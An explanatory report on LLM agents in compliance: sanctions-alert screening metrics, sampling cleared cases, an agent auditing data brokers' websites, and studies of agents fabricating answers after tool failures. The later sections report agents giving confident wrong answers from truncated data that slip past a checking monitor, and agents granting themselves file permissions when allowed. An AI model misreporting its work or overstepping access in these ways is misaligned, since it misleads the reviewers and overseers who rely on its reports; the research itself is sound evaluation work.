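Disagreement between models is another possible trigger for manual review. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes an experiment in removing duplicates from watchlists. One model decides whether two entries refer to the same person or organisation, and a second looks for reasons to distrust that decision. The entries go to manual review only if the models disagree, so errors that both models share still get through.

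Some other developers don't let their agents close cases. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) describes an anti-money-laundering agent whose cases stay open until an analyst confirms the outcome. OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) is a demonstration on synthetic data in which code checks the model's claims against calculations, and then a qualified person decides whether a report may be drafted.

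Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains that OFAC has no separate regime for AI, so a prohibited payment is presumably the same breach whether a person or an agent cleared it. From July 2027, EU anti-money-laundering rules will require "meaningful human intervention" when firms use automation to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer. If clearing an alert counts as such a decision, Huyut points out, a model that sends fewer alerts to people also reduces human involvement in the decisions that carry the risk.

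### What 96%, 96% and 100% can mean

Amazon reports that its agents achieve "96% overall accuracy with 96% precision and 100% recall rates for historical decisions". To define these measures, one of the two possible labels has to count as "positive". Each case then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP), which the agents correctly label positive; false positives (FP), which they wrongly label positive; true negatives (TN), which they correctly label negative; and false negatives (FN), which they wrongly label negative. The three measures are:

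- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)

If the percentages are exact, the agents would make 40 errors in 1,000 cases. Recall of 100% means no false negatives, so all 40 errors are false positives. Precision of 96% means 24 true positives for every false positive, or 960 true positives. That adds up to 1,000 cases, leaving no true negatives. The agents would have labelled every case positive, and a program that did so without looking at any evidence would score the same.

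Rounding allows less extreme results. The right-hand column below gives one possibility.

| Per 1,000 cases | Exact percentages | One mix that rounds to the same percentages |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 960 | 717 |
| False positives | 40 | 33 |
| False negatives | 0 | 3 |
| True negatives | 0 | 247 |

At least 67% of the cases must be positives, however Amazon rounded the three percentages, unless it measured them on different sets of cases. Amazon doesn't say which label it counted as positive, so it's unclear what the percentages show about missed sanctions matches. It says only that the recommendation agent classifies each case as "false positive or true positive", meaning that the original match was false or true.

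If a positive is a true sanctions match, the 100% recall is reassuring, because the agents cleared almost none of the listed parties in the test. But that would also mean at least two thirds of the test cases were true matches, compared with 1.3% at TikTok Pay. Amazon's second tier removes weak matches, so true ones should be more common among the cases its agents see, but two thirds would still be surprising. It seems more likely that Amazon chose a test set with many true matches.

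In that case, precision in everyday work would be much lower than 96%. In the right-hand column, the agents wrongly flag 33 of 280 false alerts, or about 12%. If they made errors at the same rates on 10,000 alerts with TikTok Pay's base rate, they would flag about 130 true matches and 1,160 false alerts, so precision would fall to 10%.

If a positive is instead a false alert, which the agents should clear, the figures fit the usual base rate much better, since 96% of the cases would be false alerts if the percentages are exact. But recall would then measure only the share of false alerts the agents cleared, not the matches they missed. Missed matches would lower precision, and 4% of the cases the agents cleared would be true sanctions matches. With exact percentages, the agents would have cleared all 40 true matches in the test. Even with the most favourable rounding, they would have cleared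 about a tenth of the true matches.

A compliance team is unlikely to publicize that result, so "true match" is the more likely meaning. Amazon could settle the question by stating how many true matches were in the test and how many of them the agents cleared.

The phrase "for historical decisions" may mean that the past decisions of Amazon's staff were treated as the correct answers. In that case, a match that both staff and agents missed would count as a correct clearance. Staff would also score 100% by definition, the score He and colleagues give TikTok Pay's human experts on both kinds of case. Amazon says its agents outperform humans, so it must have used another standard for that comparison, but it doesn't describe one.

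### What tests outside Amazon have found

Until recently, nearly all evaluation of sanctions matching took place inside vendors' laboratories, according to *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026). The paper's benchmark contains 756,000 pairs of entries that analysts labelled as the same entity or different ones. A rule-based matcher scored 91.3%, and the best language models scored 98 to 99%. The models' errors were concentrated in names transliterated between scripts.

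Allen and Hatfield also found that language models did much better than fuzzy matching. The larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more matches. However, half of the 2,756 test pairs were matches by design, so precision in this test is a poor guide to precision in a live system. The researchers used only the names and addresses of organisations, from ten countries whose main languages use the Roman alphabet. They left out individuals because the many phonetic transliterations of their names were beyond the scope of the study.

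Huyut's experiment tests a decision closer to the one Amazon's agents make. Three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, received a written policy and alerts on 12,200 invented customers. The policy allowed them to clear an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted or the names were clearly different. Small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts. The baseline was a simple rule that compared the dates and escalated every alert without a date conflict.

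The models escalated between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 screened to human investigators, while the rule escalated 24.4. The models could judge whether two similar surnames were different names, which the rule couldn't do. But the models also cleared 1.6 to 2.2% of the people on the sanctions list who had triggered an alert (after Huyut removed some faulty test cases), while the rule cleared none.

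The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek's model treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Google's Gemma mostly mistook variants of a name for different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Alibaba's Qwen assessed both the name and the date correctly but cleared the alert anyway, so a reviewer who read only its reasoning would have found the analysis correct.

Huyut concludes that code should compare the dates and the model should judge only the names, although the experiment did not test this combination. A program could also catch Qwen's typical error by checking whether the decision follows from the model's assessments. The models had no tools and ran with reasoning switched off, so their miss rates may not apply to a system like Amazon's.

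The evidence is weaker for money-laundering alerts, which flag suspicious patterns of payments rather than names. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested a system that retrieves evidence, cites it, and checks whether its decision changes when key facts change. On synthetic data, the system caught 75% of the alerts that deserved escalation, and 53% of the alerts it escalated deserved it. A simple threshold rule caught 78%, but only 18% of the alerts it escalated deserved it. The system's main benefit was therefore that it sent investigators fewer false alerts.

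### Measuring misses among closed cases

Customers whom Amazon wrongly blocks will probably complain, but sanctioned customers whom it wrongly clears have good reason to stay silent, so a firm has to look for those misses itself. Huyut recommends that human reviewers sample the alerts a model has cleared, because those alerts carry the risk.

The firm can have experienced investigators review a random sample of the cleared cases and reach their own decisions without seeing the agents' conclusions. Mixing in some escalated cases keeps the investigators from assuming that the agents cleared every case. The investigators should also retrieve the important records again, since a faulty copy that misled the agents would mislead them too.

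Suppose the investigators find no misses in n cases. If p is the true share of misses among all the cleared cases, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean cases, the firm can be 95% confident that the share of misses is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the firm needs about 3,000 clean cases. One miss in those 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%.

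This calculation assumes that investigators recognise every miss in the sample. If they recognise only 80%, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), and the firm needs 3,750 clean cases to show that the share is below 0.1%.

Agents can miss a large share of true matches even when few of the cases they clear are misses. Suppose they receive 100,000 cases, of which 1,300 are true matches, and clear 98,000. If 0.1% of the cleared cases are misses, the agents have missed 98 true matches, a miss rate of 7.5%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the firm would have to rule out more than 13 misses among the 98,000, which would take checking about 22,600 cleared cases and finding no misses.

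Stratified sampling makes better use of the investigators' time when a firm knows where errors are likely. The firm divides the cleared cases into groups and samples the riskier ones more heavily, such as names transliterated from another script or cases with no date of birth. If transliterated names make up 5% of cleared cases, a simple random sample of 3,000 contains only about 150 of them. With no misses among those 150, the upper bound on the group's miss rate is 2%. If the firm instead takes 1,500 cases from this group and 1,500 from the rest, and again finds no misses, the bound for transliterated names falls to 0.2%, but the bound for all cleared cases rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%. Stratifying also doesn't increase the sampling of risks the firm didn't think of.

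Seeded test cases measure the miss rate more directly. The firm creates test customers who should match a listed person, sends them through the system alongside real ones, and counts how many the agents clear. If the agents catch all 300 seeded cases, the miss rate for cases of that kind is below about 1%, with the same 95% confidence. Seeds that enter at the first tier also reveal matches that the search or the filter loses, which can't appear in a sample of the agents' closed cases. As with errors planted to test reviewers, the records behind each seed must be believable.

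Testers can't learn from seeds how many real matches the firm receives, or whether real sanctioned customers disguise themselves in the ways the testers imagined. Seeds can also be wrong. In Huyut's experiment, a programming error gave 21 of the supposed matches a date of birth that conflicted with the list. The date rule correctly cleared those that triggered an alert, but the analysis counted them as misses, so the rule appeared to miss 1.8% of listed people. Huyut's preregistered safety test allowed each model to miss at most two percentage points more than the rule. All three models passed when compared with the inflated figure. When Huyut excluded the faulty cases, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed.

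A rule that only compares dates should never clear a correctly built match, so Huyut traced each of the rule's misses and found the fault. A firm can run the same kind of rule on its own seeds before it tests the agents.

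## Auditing data brokers' websites with an agent

Stripe's and Amazon's agents work mostly from records their own companies hold. An agent that audits a website gets its evidence from the party it is checking, which may have reasons to make that evidence hard to reach.

Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tested an LLM-driven agent on the websites of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents a right of access, so they can ask a broker what it has collected about them. The request process must not contain dark patterns, designs that steer or obstruct users. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, cite the legal definition, which covers interfaces with "the substantial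 effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

Since August 2026, brokers have had to process deletion and opt-out requests that Californians make through a single state platform. Californians who want to see their data still have to ask each broker separately.

### What the agent did on each site

The agent used GPT-5, a 2025 model, and browser-use, a framework that lets a model control a web browser. It worked in a ReAct loop, with clicks, scrolls and text entries as its tool calls and the page's code and a screenshot as its observations. The model chose the individual actions, but the prompt set the route:

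1. Find the links in the page footer that might lead to privacy information.
2. Read those pages and list every way to make an access request, such as a form, an email address or a phone number.
3. If there is a form, select "United States", "California", "consumer" and an access request, and wait five seconds after each choice for new fields to appear.
4. Record every field and whether it is mandatory, then stop without submitting.

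The agent then labelled each of eight dark patterns as present or absent. For each label it had to give the page address, the exact text it relied on and the action that revealed it.

A fixed route can cause errors. The prompt told the agent not to open footer links labelled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information", because they normally lead to opt-out forms. But Sun and colleagues also describe a broker whose only working way to submit access requests was a link with that label. If such a link appears only in the footer, an agent that follows the prompt will miss the access request form.

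### How people supplied the ground truth

The researchers took 475 website links from California's register of data brokers and kept the 456 that worked. A person in California followed the same route on 100 of these sites, chosen at random, using their own details and also stopping before submission. The person recorded the screen with a spoken commentary.

Two annotators labelled the sites from these recordings. They marked a pattern as present if the design broke a reasonable expectation of clarity or simplicity and they could say how it impaired the request. On the first 20 sites, their agreement was 0.52 by Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed their differences and reached 0.74 on the next 20. One of them labelled the remaining 60 alone, so most of the ground truth is one person's judgement.

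The researchers found 14 patterns but dropped six that occurred fewer than 20 times, so the study doesn't show whether the agent can recognise rarer kinds of obstruction.

### Accuracy by prompt and by pattern

The agent gave the correct label in 70.8% of cases when its prompt contained only the task and the definitions. The reported figures imply that a pattern was present in about 37% of cases, so a program that always answered "absent" would have scored about 63%.

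Telling the model that it was an expert auditor for a regulator reduced accuracy to 63.6%. It found more of the patterns (recall rose from 60% to 73%), but half of its positive labels were now wrong. Adding worked examples of each pattern raised accuracy to 83.5%, by far the largest gain. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples raised it to 86.7%, though that improvement could be due to chance.

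The examples are also the main reason to be cautious about these scores, because the researchers wrote most of them from the same 100 sites on which they tested the agent. They removed details that identified a broker and added some variants from earlier research, but the agent had still seen descriptions of the kinds of obstruction in its test. Nobody labelled the other 356 sites, so the agent's accuracy on unfamiliar sites is unknown.

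The best prompt produced very different results for the eight patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | A separate request for each email address or device | 97% | 95% | 91% |
| Visual prominence | A large sign-up button beside a faint request link | 96% | 84% | 100% |
| Conflicting information | One page accepts email, another only the form | 89% | 96% | 71% |
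| Information without context | Instructions that appear only under "Contact us" | 88% | 93% | 76% |
| Feedforward ambiguity | An "access" link that leads to an opt-out form | 87% | 94% | 76% |
| Creating barriers | A demand for a government ID or a face scan | 87% | 91% | 86% |
| Privacy mazes | Instructions scattered over several pages | 82% | 62% | 73% |
| Hidden information | A link that looks like ordinary text | 70% | 85% | 41% |

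All these figures cover only the sites where the agent completed the route.

### Evidence that the agent lost or could not see

The agent did well when the evidence was on a single screen, as with an extra form field, and worse when it had to combine pages. Suppose a privacy policy says that requests by email are valid, but a help page six steps later says that only the web form counts. To notice the contradiction, the agent has to remember the policy when it reads the help page. Sun and colleagues suspect that in such cases the software had already shortened or summarised the earlier observation and lost the detail, but they did not test this. They propose that the agent keep a structured list of facts, such as every submission method it has seen, and judge the patterns only at the end. A program could then compare the entries.

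Hidden information was difficult because an agent may not see what a person sees on a page. A person skimming the page will miss a link styled as plain text, but the code clearly marks it as a link, so an agent that reads the code may find it easily and see no problem. An agent can also miss instructions in a collapsed section that it never opens. Sun and colleagues recommend opening every collapsible section and comparing the code with the screenshot after each action.

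These misses distort the estimates for the whole market. The agent flagged hidden information on 21% of the sites it completed among the 356. Multiplying that share by precision gives the correct flags, and dividing by recall adds the missed cases:

0.21 × 0.85 / 0.405 ≈ 0.44.

If the agent performed as it had in the test, about 44% of these sites hid information, more than twice the measured share. (The paper lists 21% as the ground-truth rate in the test sample too, but its accuracy figures imply that people found the pattern on about 45% of those sites.) The same correction raises the rate for barriers, the most common pattern, only slightly, from 49 to 52%. It lowers the rate for privacy mazes from 20 to 17%, because so many of the flags were false.

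Some errors were failures of judgement. A broker must avoid sending someone's data to an impostor, so a demand for proof of identity may be a safeguard or an obstacle. The researchers suggest that the agent record what the form asks for separately from its judgement of whether the request is excessive, and mark borderline cases as uncertain.

### The 19% of audits that the agent did not complete

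The browser software marked the agent's runs as successful on 95% of the test sites and 89% of the rest, but some of those runs had stopped partway through a form. Sun and colleagues therefore made the agent report anything that had blocked it, which lowered the success rates to 87% and 79%, or 81% across all 456 sites. This check still relies partly on the agent's account of its own run.

The agent failed to complete about 19 of every 100 sites. Roughly five of these failures were crashes or timeouts, five were caused by CAPTCHAs and other defences against automated visitors, and five involved forms the agent did not fully open. In two, it found no way to make a request. The rest involved unreadable files or malformed output from the agent.

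The researchers left these sites out when they calculated how common each pattern was. That is harmless only if the missing sites resemble the others. Suppose an agent audits 100 sites, completes 81, and correctly finds violations on 40 of them. The measured violation rate is 40/81, or 49%. The true rate depends on the other 19:

| Violations among the 19 uncompleted sites | Violations among all 100 | Measured rate |
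|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 49% |
| 9 | 49 | 49% |
| 14 | 54 | 49% |
| 19 | 59 | 49% |

Without further evidence, the regulator knows only that the true rate is between 40 and 59%. If obstruction stopped the agent, the true rate is near 59%. The regulator's list of suspects would then omit 19 of the 59 violators, almost a third, and those might be the most obstructive sites.

There is good reason to expect some bias of this kind. Gueorguieva and colleagues had people examine the request processes of 250 brokers. They estimate that 21% of registered brokers use a CAPTCHA and 10% have broken links or invalid contact details. One opt-out request required eight CAPTCHAs in a row. These obstacles burden people and can also stop an agent, but the agent's instructions were not to count CAPTCHAs, unreachable pages or its own failures as dark patterns. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a request form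 the agent can't find may itself be a case of hidden information or a privacy maze.

People also have trouble opting out. According to *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024), nearly 30% of attempted opt-out requests could not be submitted, did not succeed or had an unclear status. A manual study can also miss the worst sites. In *Let My Data Go*, van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2026) set out to send opt-out requests to all 535 registered brokers under an invented identity, but left out 82 that demanded too much personal information.

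However, the bias could be weaker than in the table's last row, or run the other way. A browser crash may have nothing to do with how a broker treats consumers. Gueorguieva and colleagues also found CAPTCHAs on the sites of 33% of the brokers that received more requests and 14% of those that received fewer, yet only 18% of the busier brokers left out some of the required rights, compared with 55% of the others. A site that stops the agent with a CAPTCHA may therefore be better than average in other respects.

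Sun and colleagues could test for the bias with data they already have. People labelled all 100 sites in the test sample, including the 13 that the agent did not complete, so the researchers could compare those 13 with the other 87. Thirteen sites are too few for a precise answer, but they would reveal a large difference if there is one.

A regulator can avoid most of the problem by having a person audit every site the agent doesn't complete. For this study that would mean about 88 sites, or 22 hours of work at 15 minutes each. It would also remove the incentive for brokers who know an agent is doing the audits to add a CAPTCHA to escape them.

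### Triage, and the proof an enforcement case needs

Auditing all 456 sites cost roughly $240, or about $0.52 per broker. Sun and colleagues conclude that such agents are best suited to triage, in which the agent flags suspicious sites and people decide the borderline cases. Gueorguieva and colleagues likewise suggest that reviews of request processes could help regulators set priorities. They tried to automate a related task, checking whether privacy policies reported the required statistics, but the policies varied so much that they did the work by hand.

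The figures support triage for some patterns more than others. Of 100 sites flagged for barriers, about nine would be false alarms, and a reviewer could quickly dismiss many of them by reading the quoted text. Of 100 flagged for privacy mazes, 38 would be false alarms, and a reviewer would have to retrace the whole route to check each flag. Triage also leaves the unflagged sites unexamined, so the regulator should check a random sample of them, as with the sanctions cases that agents clear.

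An audit that stops before submitting a request also doesn't test how brokers handle one. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), 195 of 454 brokers never responded to an access request.

Sun and colleagues say their labels describe interfaces and are not findings that anyone broke the law. The distinction matters because the same form field can be lawful in one request and unlawful in another. In its *Order of Decision* (2026) against the broker LocateSmarter, the California Privacy Protection Agency explains that a business may verify identity for an access request but not for an opt-out. LocateSmarter's opt-out form required a mailing address and the last four digits of the Social Security number. The company agreed to pay $116,490, which also covered its failure to register on time.

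The order reproduces the form, gives the year in which the company used it and cites the rules the company broke. It also states that LocateSmarter could have identified people with less sensitive data that it held, which a browser agent could not have learned from the website. LocateSmarter admitted the facts in a settlement, so the evidence did not have to be defended at a hearing.

A regulator preparing a contested case would first need dated screenshots of every step, with the page addresses and the code. Sun and colleagues saved these along with video, so someone else can check the agent's description against the page. When the agent correctly found a pattern, its explanation was accurate 98.5% of the time. That figure excludes false alarms, which may come with equally specific quotations.

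Repeating the run on another day would show whether the obstacle was a lasting feature of the site or a temporary fault. Sun and colleagues don't report how often two runs on the same site agree. Agreement between runs would show that the result is stable, but a second run with the same model is not an independent check.

A person therefore has to confirm the violation, preferably by going through the site from California before reading the agent's conclusion. She can try the links, see what the form requires and decide whether the rule for that type of request allows it. The two annotators often disagreed at first, even with shared definitions, so a second person should judge any case that depends on whether a requirement is excessive.

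## What agents report when a tool fails

When the agent that audited data brokers could not complete a site, the researchers could count the site as incomplete. Other tool failures don't show in the agent's report. If a query returns only half of a customer's payments, an agent can still add them up and report the sum as the total.

An agent whose tool has failed may still reach the right answer by retrying or finding another source. If it can't, it may say so, which is an honest failure, or it may give a specific answer that is wrong or unsupported by the evidence, which is a fabrication. Fabrication here includes answers that were not invented, such as a total the agent calculated correctly from incomplete data. A compliance department can hand an honest failure to a person, but it may miss a fabrication because the case looks finished.

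### A test with real files and planned faults

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often agents do each of these things. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, has eight tools. Four read, write, list and search for files, and the other four run a limited set of shell commands, query a SQLite database, request data from a local web server and do arithmetic. The files are in a real file system, so an agent that tries to open a forbidden file gets the operating system's own error message.

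The researchers wrote 30 tasks that need between two and seven tool calls. Each has a known correct answer and a second route to it in case the main one fails. Each faulted run contains one of nine faults, which begins at a call the researchers chose in advance. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear on half of the retries. The other six never clear: denied permission, a missing login, a missing file, a script that ends with an error, malformed output and truncated data. With truncated data, the call appears to succeed but returns only some of the rows. (If the call goes to the web server, this fault changes the numbers instead.)

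Each of the four agents ran a different model in a ReAct loop: Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, two open models from Meta; DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model; and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Each agent attempted every task three times under each fault that applied to that task, for 525 faulted runs per agent and 2,100 in total.

Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the ground truth and graded it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. The researchers first tried to classify runs by behaviour, such as getting stuck in retries or drifting from the question, but two language models agreed on only 67% of a sample of 216 runs. With the three outcomes, the two models agreed on 94%.

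### Correct answers and fabrications by model

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Share of definite answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 28% |

The last column is calculated from the others. It leaves out honest failures, because someone who receives a definite answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong.

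Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. The two would score about equally on a test that counted only correct answers, so a firm relying on that test could choose the model that produces more false findings for its reviewers.

Honest failures include runs that ended without any answer, so a run could be graded this way even if the agent never noticed a problem. Kaynar and colleagues also ran every task without a fault but report only the faulted runs. Some of the wrong answers, especially those from the smallest Llama model, may therefore be ones the agents would have given with working tools.

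### Truncated data and denied permission

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Denied permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Missing login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
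| Missing file | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, an agent was asked for total revenue, but its tool returned a truncated result with only half of the rows. It answered "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct figure was $48,750. If a rule required closer review of any merchant with revenue above $40,000, the agent would clear this merchant, and its note would cite a real file and a correct sum of the rows it had received.

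The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates how often agents fabricate when the fault affects their results. In 17 of the 324 runs with this fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. In another 84, the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If none of those 101 runs ended in a fabrication, the rate among the other 223 was about 56%.

When agents were denied permission to use a tool, they admitted that they could not complete the task in 78.1% of runs. They gave a definite answer in only about 22%, but 70% of those answers were wrong. Because the error message is in the trace, code can catch many of these cases by sending a case to a person whenever the agent was denied access to a required source and still reached a conclusion.

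The agents rarely recovered from denied permission because the test stopped them from changing the permissions. When the researchers allowed them to do so, DeepSeek's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest Llama model's rose only from zero to 4.2%. A bank would not want a review agent to give itself access to a file it isn't permitted to open, so in compliance work it is better for the agent to fail and report that it was denied access.

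Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their data, the fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. Both shares are small, and the ranking depends heavily on one fault, truncated data. Fabrication rates for the other eight faults range from 6% to 16%, a narrower range than the 5.5% to 26% across the four models.

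Other experiments support the narrower claim that agents handle visible errors better than invisible ones. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that fabrication depended most on whether the tool signalled its failure. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so they may have flagged some of the wrong values by luck.

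A wrong value from a tool often leaves an agent's actions unchanged and affects only what it reports. In Kraishan's trials, agents that received a wrong value left the system in the expected final state 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two runs without faults. In review work the report is the product, so a test that scores only the final state would miss most of the damage.

### The evidence for silent ingestion

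Kaynar and colleagues attribute these fabrications to silent ingestion, in which the agent builds on a faulty result without questioning it. The retry counts are evidence against the alternative explanation, that agents retry a failing call until they run short of steps and then make something up. When the fault never cleared, agents that retried a failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, while those that retried at least three times fabricated in 7.0% and failed honestly in 82.2%.

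This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it counts only retries of calls that returned an error. Runs with truncated data return no error, so they fall into the group with few retries and raise its fabrication rate. Without them, that group's rate is about 15%, still higher than 7.0% but much closer to it.

The researchers therefore also counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned truncated or malformed data. In 554 of 609 such runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps. An agent that didn't repeat the call may still have noticed the fault and gone to another source.

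The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the content of the faulty result. The tool, the call and the persistence of the fault stayed the same across 324 runs for each kind of content:

| Content returned | Correct | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | about 20% |
| A message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% |

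Agents that received no data gave more correct answers than agents that received partial data. Presumably the tool's refusal led them to look for a second route, while a partial result gave them no reason to. A tool that can't return a complete result should therefore return an error instead of a partial result.

The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and 0% of runs with a refusal, while the smallest Llama model fabricated in 37% and 33%. The Llama model's fabrications must also have had causes other than partial data.

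### Written reasoning and honesty instructions

Kaynar and colleagues repeated the runs without written reasoning, so the agents chose each action directly. The share of correct answers barely changed, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% when the data was truncated. The agents were giving wrong answers where they would otherwise have admitted failure. The researchers suggest that writing out the reasoning gives an agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it.

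Kraishan's results appear to conflict with this, but the two studies measured different things. In Kraishan's study, reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family, although they changed their next action more often. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote about it, so a model that spotted the fault in its private reasoning and changed its plan without mentioning it would be recorded as missing it. The reasoning models recovered no more often than the ordinary ones.

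Extra reasoning didn't help in another test either. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, gave two DeepSeek-V4 models faulty tool results without an error message. The models completed 27 of 160 tasks with extended reasoning and 27 of 160 without it. Reflecting on a failure doesn't clearly help either. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, found that agents built to reflect on their failures recovered from 35 of 52 faults, compared with 38 of 47 for plain ReAct agents, though the models were older and the samples small.

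An instruction to be honest reduced fabrication when errors were visible. Kaynar and colleagues told the agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value that no tool had returned. Fabrications fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall and from 15% to 6% when permission was denied, with almost no loss of correct answers. With truncated data, fabrications went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that hasn't detected the missing data has no reason to answer differently under the instruction.

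Kraishan added a line to the prompt telling two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. This did not improve their detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* describes a more effective prompt that cut dishonest answers roughly tenfold. In its tests, the tool always returned unusable data and the model had no other way to find the value, so reporting the failure was always the right response. None of the nine agent-building frameworks the paper examined specified what the model should do when a tool fails, so developers who want it to report failures honestly have to write that instruction themselves.

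### A monitor that checks the answer against the evidence

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor around a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents. Once an error has appeared in the trace, this model reviews every step and can send the agent advice up to five times. The final answer then goes through four stages:

1. Grounding: code extracts the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
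2. Surface: if the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. Recompute: for sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the results differ. This happens before the grounding stage can object, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. Drift: in the remaining cases, the model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

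After an objection, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer, but the answer isn't blocked, so a mistaken objection does less harm. An early version of the check, which simply asked the model whether an answer was fabricated, made many mistakes. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the drift stage, 54.7% of answers were correct and 13.4% were fabrications. The two Llama agents improved most, one from 19% to 39% correct and the other from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The recompute stage caused some of the losses because it misinterpreted tasks that asked for a converted total and rejected correct answers.

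It is unclear how much of the gain came from checking answers, because the monitor's model also advised the agents during the run and no experiment tested that advice without the final stages. A weak agent would probably do better with a stronger model advising it, even without those stages. The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, most of them for this supervision.

With truncated data, the monitor lowered fabrications only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift stage, the rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than with no monitor. The $32,000 answer passes because it matches the data the agent received. The recompute stage adds up the retrieved rows and gets $32,000, and the answer passes the grounding stage because that total follows from real tool output. The surface stage doesn't apply because the answer states a number, and the drift stage finds that the agent answered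 the right question.

The monitor supervising the runs did not help either, because it starts only after an error. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data.

Another weakness of the grounding stage for compliance work is that it flags an output only if none of the main values appears in the evidence. A review note usually contains several such values, so one with the right company number and an invented birth date would pass, despite breaking the rule that each claim must point to an observation.

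### Completeness checks

A program needs information about the whole data set, from outside the part the agent received, to detect missing rows. Three checks that use such information are common in ordinary data processing, and a fourth can find gaps in numbered records.

| Check | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected row count | The source reports how many records match the query, and code compares this with the number received | Wrong values in rows that did arrive |
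| Control total | The source adds up an amount over all matching records, and code adds up the rows received | Errors that cancel out, and wrong names or dates |
| End-of-file marker | The sender writes a last line, and code rejects a file without it | Rows missing from the middle |
| Sequence numbers | Code looks for gaps in the numbering of records | Rows missing from the end |

In the revenue example, the row count would have shown that half of the rows were missing. The control total would have been $48,750, $16,750 more than the agent's sum. For the web responses in which RetryRealistic changed the numbers, only a control total would have helped.

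The expected count should come from a separate count query, which the database answers with a single number, so a limit on returned rows doesn't affect it. If the tool instead counts the rows after cutting a list to 50, the two numbers will agree and the check will miss the truncation. The harness should run the query and compare the counts, because an agent that sees nothing wrong with its data has no reason to do either.

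Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) showed how often real services would need completeness checks, which Kaynar and colleagues did not test. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, they sent requests to 15 public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces programs use to query them. They could test 14 of the databases by requesting more records per page than allowed, and six of these returned fewer records than requested without an error. Ten of the 15 ignored a misspelled or misnamed filter and returned the count for all records, which in one case was 691 times too large.

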